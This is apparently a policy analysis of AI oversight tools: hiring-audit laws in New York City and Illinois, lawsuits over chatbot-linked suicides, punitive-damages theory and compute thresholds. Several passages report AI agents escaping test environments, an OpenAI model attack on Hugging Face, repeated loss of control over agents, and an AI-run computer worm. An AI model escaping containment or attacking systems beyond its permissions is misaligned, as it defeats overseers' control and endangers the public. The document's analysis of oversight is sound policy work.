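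Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the audits' quality, data and methods, how companies posted them, and whether the auditors were independent. The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and more use of its own technical experts. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their firm would benefit from stricter enforcement.

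The city has since given the department more money, more staff and a new commissioner, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. Enforcement may therefore improve, but the department still relies on complaints from applicants, who rarely know how the software treated anyone else.

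Local Law 144 relies on publicity to reduce discrimination. If applicants can avoid employers with biased tools, employers have a reason to choose fairer ones and software companies have a reason to make them. But the students often struggled to find the audits, and employers don't have to offer another way to apply unless a different law requires it. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

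### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that only Illinois requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year. NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

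The duty applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above California's computing threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as California does. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the response to serious incidents, and risks from models the company uses internally.

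The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer therefore writes much of the standard for its own audit. If the framework requires a test for help with biological weapons before every release, the auditor can check whether staff ran it. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to object if the framework sets the danger threshold too high. The auditor's recommendations are about better ways to ensure compliance.

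The auditing firm must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the firm nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require auditors to read these on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't specify whether auditors may run their own tests on a model.

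The auditor's signed report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls, and list the methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have the audit done. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue.

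The Hugging Face breach shows how much a legal right of access could matter, because OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could study. Under the Illinois Act, OpenAI could not withhold material that the auditor reasonably needed to check whether it had followed its framework for internal use. But the audit is annual, so it would have helped only if an earlier one had exposed the weak test environment. The audit also covers the part of the Act on frameworks and transparency but not the separate duty to report incidents, so an auditor could find that a developer has a good procedure for responding to incidents without checking that it reported every one to the state.

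Large developers already have to publish frameworks under California's law, so the gain from Illinois's audits will come from the faults they expose or deter. There is some evidence that outside scrutiny can do this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems when they tested models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. Those institutes examined the models themselves, but an Illinois auditor could satisfy the Act mainly by examining documents and procedures.

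### What one audit could do for both risks

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover a whole frontier developer, including its unreleased models, its security and how it makes decisions. They want auditors to examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Such an audit would cover both a chatbot that worsens a user's suicidal thoughts and a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

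Information security may be the closest AI equivalent to closing a coal plant, which reduces both local air pollution and carbon emissions. An intruder in a developer's systems might steal model weights, which criminals could use without safeguards, or users' private conversations. If the same login controls protect both, an auditor who finds a weakness in them helps prevent both thefts. Illinois requires frameworks to cover only the weights of unreleased models, but adding users' data would probably cost little, because the auditor would already be examining the company's security.

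Auditors can also check whether a company follows its own procedures for either kind of risk. For example, a chatbot developer might promise to review automatic alerts about users who may be suicidal and users who seem to be planning an attack. An auditor could sample both kinds of alert and check how quickly staff responded and whether managers overruled them. The auditor would use the same sampling method for both, but would need different experts to judge whether the responses were adequate.

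| Part of the audit | New York City | Illinois | Useful for both risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Auditor has no stake in the employer or the result | No financial interest either way, and pay cannot depend on the result | Yes |
| Access | Employer often lacks the software company's data | All materials reasonably necessary | Yes, if the law binds whoever holds the data |
| Records | Employers can overwrite old audits online | Developer keeps the full report while a model is in use and for five more years | Yes |
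| Check on procedures | Not required | Main part of the audit | Yes |
| Tests | Selection rates by race and sex | Developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk | No |
| Skills | Statistics and employment | Frontier-model safety | Only partly |
| System examined | A hiring tool | A developer and its frontier models | No |

A statistician who can calculate selection rates may not know whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms form consortia or hire subcontractors to cover such gaps. Even a consortium could not assess a hiring tool by auditing only the company that trained the underlying model, because discrimination also depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's cut-off score. Brundage and colleagues leave companies that only use other developers' models out of their proposal, and expect separate checks for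 particular uses. New York City's law, by contrast, binds employers, but most of them lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the training data.

Some Illinois lawmakers have tried to address both risks in one law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, as introduced, would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a single plan for public safety and child protection. It also provides for outside audits of large frontier developers. The law that Pritzker signed does not require a child protection plan, and its supporters have said they may address child safety and chatbots later.

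Better oversight of auditors could improve both kinds of audit. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw accreditation from a firm that did poor work or hid a conflict of interest. The Comptroller's findings suggest that hiring audits need something similar. Gerchick and colleagues recommend simpler improvements to the records, such as a public archive of every audit in a standard format, which would stop companies from quietly replacing old results.

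Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because governments may lack the necessary expertise and speed. New York City's experience supports this concern, but it also shows that private audits do little when the public authority overseeing them cannot recognise a bad one. California instead relies on government bodies to check what developers disclose, and Singer and colleagues argue that the state will need to strengthen its own system for evaluating AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that assess AI companies or models, including METR and Apollo Research, and such organisations would gain work if governments adopted the paper's proposals.

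### False assurance, paid auditors and leaks

A weak audit can be worse than none if people trust it. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news reports suggested that employers would have to prove their software free of bias. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. In Illinois, the public may similarly take a clean report to mean that a model is safe, when it means only that the developer substantially followed its own framework and met its disclosure duties.

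To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose giving each audit one of four "assurance levels". Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Each report would also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and would expire when those conditions changed. Because changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, neither of which Illinois requires. The assurance levels would help regulators and insurers more than ordinary users, who may notice only that a company passed.

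Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Illinois forbids basing an auditor's pay on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract may still go easy on a client. The Act doesn't stop a developer from dismissing a critical auditor and hiring a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors. If a regulator collected a fee from each developer and chose the auditor, the developer would have much less influence, though the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

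A required measurement can also draw attention away from what it doesn't cover. Nearly all the New York City audits reported results only for the groups the law lists, so they left out age and disability. An employer might adjust its tool until the ratios for race and sex reach 0.8 and never check whether the tool rejects disabled applicants. Illinois's audits could likewise lead a developer to move staff from chatbot safety to catastrophic risk, because an outsider will check only the latter. Nobody has measured either effect. Gerchick and colleagues would have auditors test more groups, and Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. Both changes would make audits more expensive, and a wider audit on a fixed budget may examine each risk less thoroughly.

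Deep access creates a security risk, because an auditor who can see unreleased models or the details of a weapons test can leak them or be hacked. Audits of hiring tools can similarly expose applicants' personal data. Illinois addresses the risk for frontier models by allowing on-site review and limits on copying, and by exempting auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or using AI to summarise it. These precautions seem adequate for documents, which banks and defence contractors already show to outsiders under similar rules. But an auditor who cannot take notes will find it harder to prove a violation later, so a developer could use the same precautions to weaken the audit.

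### Verdict

Researchers still cannot judge whether Local Law 144 works, even after more than three years of enforcement. Its audits examine part of how hiring tools can lead to discrimination, but the law sets no minimum standard, nobody knows how many employers break it, and researchers have no evidence that it has made hiring fairer. Better enforcement might change this, but the law would still reduce only present harm.

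No one can judge Illinois's audit requirement before the first audits in 2028. If the audits work, they will mainly reduce catastrophic risk, and the size of the reduction will depend on how strict developers make their own frameworks.

An audit of a whole frontier developer, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would probably reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk for people exposed to that developer's models. Lawmakers would have to include harm to users in the audit's scope, set standards that the developer doesn't write, and give someone the power to discipline bad auditors. Job applicants would still need a separate audit of the hiring tool, with access to the software company's data and an investigation whenever a ratio falls too low.

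## Liability: chatbot injury suits and damages no company could pay

Liability can make a company more careful even if no auditor or regulator examines its products. American families and state governments are now suing chatbot developers over deaths, delusions and the use of children's data. A large developer can pay for harms of that size, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent one.

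### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had been having sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). The chatbot ran on Character.AI, an app from a company founded by two former Google engineers. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024. Her claims included negligence and product liability, the two main legal grounds for seeking damages for an injury.

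To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. In a product liability claim, she must show that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused her injury. Under strict product liability, she does not have to show that the maker was careless.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the main claims go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the claimant's facts are true, so the judge decided only that the claims could succeed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she found that releasing the app had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that the companies could control, which supported a duty of care. She also accepted that the app is a product if the defect lies in its design and not in the ideas it expresses, as Winston & Strawn's *Is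 an AI Chatbot a Product* explains. On that reasoning, a missing age check could count as a defect.

The companies argued that the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce. The Free Speech Center reports that the judge was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, although she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. She also let Garcia argue that Google was a "component part manufacturer". Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* attributes this to allegations that Google built the first version of the underlying model and helped to integrate its models into the app. If other courts agree, a company that supplies a model may have to pay for injuries from someone else's product built on that model.

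In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the companies agreed to settle it and similar cases from other states, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

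In October 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks. The lawsuits probably contributed to this decision, but the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the question of cause

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a safer design was impractical.

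OpenAI argues that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. Its filing, as summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), states that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. Under California law, a product can be a "substantial factor" in a death without being the only one. But if a jury decides that he would have died anyway, OpenAI owes nothing, even if the design was defective.

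Causation is even harder to prove when a user hurts someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a federal case about a murder-suicide, the judge said that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). Proof that OpenAI knew about one risk may therefore not support a claim over the other.

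In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, and paused them until a trial judge was in place (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). No court has yet ruled in these cases on whether ChatGPT caused a death. Courts can act faster when the danger is ongoing. In April a woman sued because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

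On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. A year later it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found that some of these protections don't work as intended.

### The state suits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share lawyers and long passages of text. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

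The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted with suicide and violence, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. To prove deception, a state generally has to show that a company misled the public, but not that a chatbot caused someone's death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the Raine case.

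The complaints also cover the models that attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents and that Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI answered that it already protects children and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July attack. It also wants to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

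California went further on November 16 with a suit devoted to the July attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during tests. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which means endangering the public at large.

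Unlike SB 53's reporting rule, the older laws in this suit set no minimum death toll or dollar loss, so the state can act on a near miss. Civil penalties may be modest, since the Unfair Competition Law caps them at $2,500 per violation, and a court order could matter more. In August, Meta settled the states' claims about teenage social media use for $17 billion, by the Attorney General's count, or $18 billion, by the Associated Press's. It also agreed to default time limits, age checks and an independent auditor. A similar deal with OpenAI could have an auditor check both its protections for teenagers and its test environments.

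### When the harm exceeds the company's wealth

A company is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can lose no more than it owns, so it ignores the part of any possible harm above that amount.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm:

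expected harm = 1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

expected payment = 1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million

The developer's financial incentive to prevent the disaster is one hundredth of the expected harm. Suppose better containment would cost $1 billion and halve the risk. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but reduce the developer's expected payment by only $50 million, so a developer concerned only with liability would not buy it. Such a developer would also have no reason to make a $10 trillion disaster ten times smaller, because it would go bankrupt either way.

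In a chatbot death case, by contrast, even a $50 million award would be only 0.05% of the developer's value, so the developer would expect to pay in full. Executives also have reasons to guard against a catastrophe that don't depend on civil liability, including their reputations, the criminal law and their own survival. The question here is how much liability adds to those reasons.

The $100 million figure is also optimistic, because a company's market value would collapse once it faced a claim of that size, leaving creditors to divide its cash and data centres. And the calculation assumes that someone can sue. People who would have been born later have no claim, and the developer would pay nothing if a catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed the potential claimants.

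Surviving claimants would still have to prove what caused their injuries. If a criminal released a pathogen after asking a model for advice, the developer could argue that the same advice was in textbooks, that the criminal's own act was the real cause, or that the criminal had used another developer's model. Hugging Face could not trace its attackers until OpenAI came forward, and a criminal who ran an open model on a private computer might leave no logs.

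### Strict liability, insurance and state backing

Strict liability would spare claimants from proving that a developer was careless, which is useful when nobody agrees on what reasonable care for a frontier model involves. But it wouldn't increase the amount a company can pay, and Shavell found that it can make a judgment-proof company less careful than negligence does.

Under strict liability, a precaution that costs the same developer $60 million and halves the risk is not worth buying, because it reduces the expected payment by only $50 million, from $100 million to $50 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts regard this precaution as reasonable care, it reduces the expected payment by the full $100 million, so the developer buys it. This advantage of negligence depends on judges knowing which precautions are reasonable and being able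 to check them.

Compulsory insurance raises the amount available for victims. It also gives developers a reason to be careful before any harm occurs, if insurers charge less for safer models. If the developer had to buy $400 billion of cover, its expected cost would rise to $500 million, or 5% of the expected harm. But all the world's reinsurers together have capital equal to less than a tenth of the $10 trillion in harm. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to set prices from, and some are trying to avoid even ordinary AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

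Nuclear power offers a model for state involvement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Their liability is capped at the total these provide, about $16 billion, and Congress has committed to decide how to handle any further losses. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout draws on this history to propose strict but limited liability for AI developers, with compulsory insurance. Victims would be more likely to receive some money, and insurers would have a reason to inspect their clients. However, a $16 billion cap would cut the developer's expected payment from $100 million to $16 million.

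In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the state insure the part of the risk that private companies cannot, and charge each developer a fee based on expert estimates of the danger. A fee of $9.9 billion would close the gap in the example. Developers would pay it before any disaster and without a court ruling, but the government would have to quantify a risk that experts dispute. The government would also need to lower the fee promptly when a developer became safer, because otherwise the fee would only be a tax on size.

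### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that some ordinary injuries reveal that a developer risked a much larger harm, one it could never have paid for. He proposes that courts hearing suits over these injuries add punitive damages for that uninsured risk, while the company is still solvent and the victims can still sue.

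In the example, the uninsured part of the expected harm is $10 billion minus $100 million, or $9.9 billion. Suppose the same flaw also leads, on average, to 20 smaller accidents, each with $10 million of ordinary damages. To make the developer bear the whole risk, a court would add

$9.9 billion ÷ 20 = $495 million

to each award. The $1 billion containment system would then be worth buying if it made both the accidents and the catastrophe less likely.

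| Rule | Developer's expected cost of the catastrophic risk | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or strict liability | $100 million | 1% |
| Compulsory insurance for a further $400 billion | $500 million | 5% |
| Liability limited to $16 billion, as for reactors | $16 million | 0.16% |
| State insurance with an accurate fee | $10 billion | 100% |
| Weil's punitive damages in full | $10 billion | 100% |
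| Weil's punitive damages, at most nine times ordinary damages | $1.9 billion | 19% |

Weil's is the only one of these fixes that makes a lawsuit over a present harm also deter catastrophe. It works only if the same precautions prevent both harms, so Weil would reserve the largest awards for cases where preventing the smaller harm does most to prevent the larger one. Raine's death is a weak candidate because OpenAI could prevent similar deaths with age checks and better crisis responses, neither of which would stop an agent from escaping a test. The Hugging Face breach is a much stronger candidate because the monitoring and containment that would have prevented it would also help against a more dangerous model.

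Judges would have to change several rules to award such damages. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. The Supreme Court also indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. In the example, that would limit the punitive part of each award to $90 million and the total to $1.8 billion. Even with this limit, the developer's incentive would be 19 times stronger than under ordinary liability.

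A second precedent, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), may be harder to overcome. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and almost everyone at risk in a catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature could try to avoid this problem by instead charging companies a fee for each dangerous incident.

Finally, someone has to estimate the risk. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the extra award in each case would fall from $495 million to about $5 million. Expert witnesses for the two sides could easily disagree by more than a factor of 100. Even a rough award might improve on the present rule, under which companies in practice pay nothing for the uninsured risk.

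### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with damage to private property and data. It also ends member states' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability.

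The Directive would help a European family in the Raines' position. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can also presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. But the Directive does not provide compensation for discrimination alone, so it would not have helped most of the parents in the Dutch benefits scandal. Removing a legal cap on damages also does not make a bankrupt company able to pay them.

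The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of that gap by making it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in negligence claims, including claims about discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants must therefore rely on national negligence rules, which differ from country to country.

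The United States has no general federal law on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue over defective ones. It would settle nationally whether AI systems are products, which the Garcia ruling decided for only one case. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from many claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers publish details of how the systems work and where they fail. Injured clients would then have to seek compensation mainly from the professional.

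Since January 2026, a defendant in California cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. This removes an obvious defence in cases about AI agents, though the claimant must still prove that the system caused the harm. The frontier AI laws in California and New York give injured people no new right to sue.

### Secrecy, defensive design and small companies

A company may avoid investigating its own products if the results could be used against it. Failure-to-warn claims depend on what a developer knew, and the damages Weil proposes would grow with evidence of catastrophic risk. Lawyers may therefore advise staff not to write down their worst findings. Settlements can also hide lessons from other developers. Nobody outside the Garcia negotiations knows what the companies agreed to pay or change.

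Lawsuits can also uncover evidence. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Courts could discourage deliberate ignorance by treating a failure to test as carelessness. Some legal protection for companies that report early might also help.

Liability may lead developers to choose designs that protect themselves more than their users. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide would be easy to defend in court but could cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to. When Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors, lawyers for the families suing it worried about how the sudden loss would affect teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots. A broad duty to warn of violence could also lead companies to read more private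 conversations and report more innocent people to the police.

Strict liability and compulsory insurance would be hardest on small companies, some of which would leave the market. Their exit may be desirable if they build dangerous models, because a company with few assets has the least to lose from a disaster. The loss of companies that make ordinary products would leave users with fewer choices and large developers with more power. Insurance requirements should therefore depend on what a system can do, rather than apply equally to every company that uses AI.

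Without compulsory insurance, companies can respond to liability by moving hazardous work to firms with few assets to lose. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that such efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could similarly leave its riskiest tests to a thinly funded contractor.

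### Verdict

Existing American liability law probably reduces present harms from chatbots, but it does little about catastrophic risk. The suits pressure companies over product design, the defendants can pay damages, and Character.AI made a major change while it was being sued. The evidence is still thin, because no court has ruled on causation and regulators were also pressing Character.AI.

It is too early to judge the state suits over OpenAI's agents. They could reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk if they lead to binding rules on containment and monitoring as well as better protection for users. The EU's revised directive cannot be judged until courts apply it, but it will probably reduce only present harms.

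Weil's punitive damages would probably reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk where the same fix works for small accidents and catastrophes. Courts would have to award them without proof of malice, accept rough estimates of risk, and find a way around the constitutional limits. The damages would do nothing about a danger that causes no smaller harm first. Only a fee or a rule that applies in advance could work against that kind of danger.

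## Compute oversight: training thresholds, chip controls and limits on data centres

A rule about computing power, or "compute", can apply before anyone uses a model, unlike a lawsuit. Governments can attach legal duties to large training runs, check who rents chips, restrict chip sales, or limit data centres. Brauner and Chan support such oversight as a way to address both present harms and catastrophic risk, but many of the systems behind present harms use very little compute.

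### Why governments can oversee chips

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, summarises the standard argument for compute oversight, which comes from Sastry and colleagues. Frontier developers train their models in huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Chip sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers, and anyone with access to the records can count the chips and the operations they perform. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and few developers can afford enough of them to train a frontier model, so regulators have few companies to watch. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them at almost no cost.

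Compute also gives early warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before building it, and that data-centre operators may be able to verify the amount.

### Estimating training computation

For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

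Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction and four more to work out how to correct it.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

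This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under half the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The research group Epoch AI gives the same estimate.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule counts only the active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, has 49 billion active parameters. The Decoder reports that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the EU threshold. The EU counts cumulative training computation, so the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant could easily take it over the threshold.

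Outsiders often cannot do this calculation because developers keep the numbers secret. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates computation from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It wrongly put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU threshold. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own records.

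By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models whose training had probably used more than 10^25 operations. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

### Which systems the thresholds cover

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties, much as the American state laws do above theirs. Neither threshold covers most of the systems behind well-known present harms:

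| System | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the US states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefit-fraud model | No | No |
| Specialised hiring tool | No | No |
| App that makes fake nude images | Almost certainly not | No |
| Companion chatbot built on GPT-4o | Yes | No |
| Companion chatbot built on a small open model | No | No |
| Frontier agents that escape a test | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Specialised biology model | None known by mid-2025 | None known by mid-2025 |
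| Computer worm run by a small open model | Probably not | No |

Image models take relatively little computing power to train. Stable Diffusion 3 took less than 10^23 operations, under a hundredth of the EU threshold of 10^25, and Epoch AI found no image model above that threshold. A threshold low enough to cover the models behind fake-nude apps would also cover thousands of harmless models, so lawmakers would do better to regulate the apps directly.

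Companion chatbots cause the main present harm that a training threshold can cover. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine lawsuit, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which would put it above the EU threshold but below the American one. Even in Europe, the extra duties fall on the model's developer, so a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model may have none of them, although it decides how the chatbot talks to lonely teenagers.

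The thresholds cover catastrophic risks better, though not completely. OpenAI doesn't publish its training computation, but California officials assessed the Hugging Face breach under SB 53, which suggests they regard its models as covered. Specialised biology models, which might help someone design a pathogen, are harder to cover, as Epoch AI found none trained with more than 10^25 operations. The thresholds would probably also miss the University of Toronto's computer worm, because the local machines it ran on cannot hold the largest models.

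### How well computation tracks danger

A fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger as developers learn to achieve the same abilities with less computation. Kembery cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 13 months. If it halves every 8.4 months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 about 28 months later, and its developer would no longer have duties under the American laws.

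DeepSeek's models illustrate this. By the rule of six, the initial training of its newer model, V4.1-Flash, took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, less than half as many as V4-Pro's. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the two models had comparable knowledge, reasoning and coding ability at that stage. After further training, V4.1-Flash matched leading closed models on several tests of agents but lagged behind them on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, which may matter more for weapons.

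Developers keep using more compute to train models, so ordinary models eventually pass any fixed threshold. Epoch AI warns that regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would exempt harmless models, but it would also exempt more models that are both efficient and dangerous.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still favours compute thresholds because no set of tests can detect every risk from a new kind of model. The paper would let regulators change the threshold quickly based on test results. The California report would use training computation only as a first filter, to find developers that deserve closer attention, because computation is a poor guide to how people will use a model. The EU partly solves this problem by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or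 impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

Thresholds also ignore the computation a model uses when it answers. A model can write out long chains of reasoning, or try a problem many times and pick the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 training operations but might take only 10^24 if the model used much more computation on each answer. Such a model would be far below both thresholds.

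*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that includes both kinds of computation:

score = a × log(training computation) + b × log(answering computation)

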